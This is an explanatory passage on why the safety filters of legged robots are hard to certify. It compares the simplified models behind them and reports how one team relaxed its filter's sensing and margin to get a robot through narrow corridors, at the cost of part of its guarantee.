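In their 2026 review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues conclude that verifying and certifying the safety of legged robots' control policies "remains an open problem". They see a substantial gap between the movements robots can perform and those anyone can prove safe. One reason is that a safe state is hard to define when the robot can't observe everything that matters, such as how firmly the ground will hold.

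The models behind these safeguards make the gap easy to see:

| Model | Numbers in its state | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Car (Lin and colleagues) | 3 | Height, tilt and legs |
| Pendulum (Paredes and Hereid) | 4 | Changes in height, slipping, the motion of the legs |
| Single rigid body (Yang and colleagues, 2022) | 12 | The angles and speeds of the joints |
| Full simulation (Shirwatkar and colleagues) | 36 | Differences between the simulator and the real world |

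Only the full simulation includes the legs, and it is also the one that comes without a proof.

In principle, engineers can close the gap by treating everything a simple model leaves out as a disturbance, and Lin and colleagues note that the limit on disturbances can always be set high enough to cover the model's errors. But a filter designed for large disturbances severely restricts what the robot can do. In narrow corridors their robot made too little progress, so they ignored laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of it and removed the 0.49-metre safety margin. The robot then got through the corridors without a collision, but these changes removed part of the basis for the safety guarantee.
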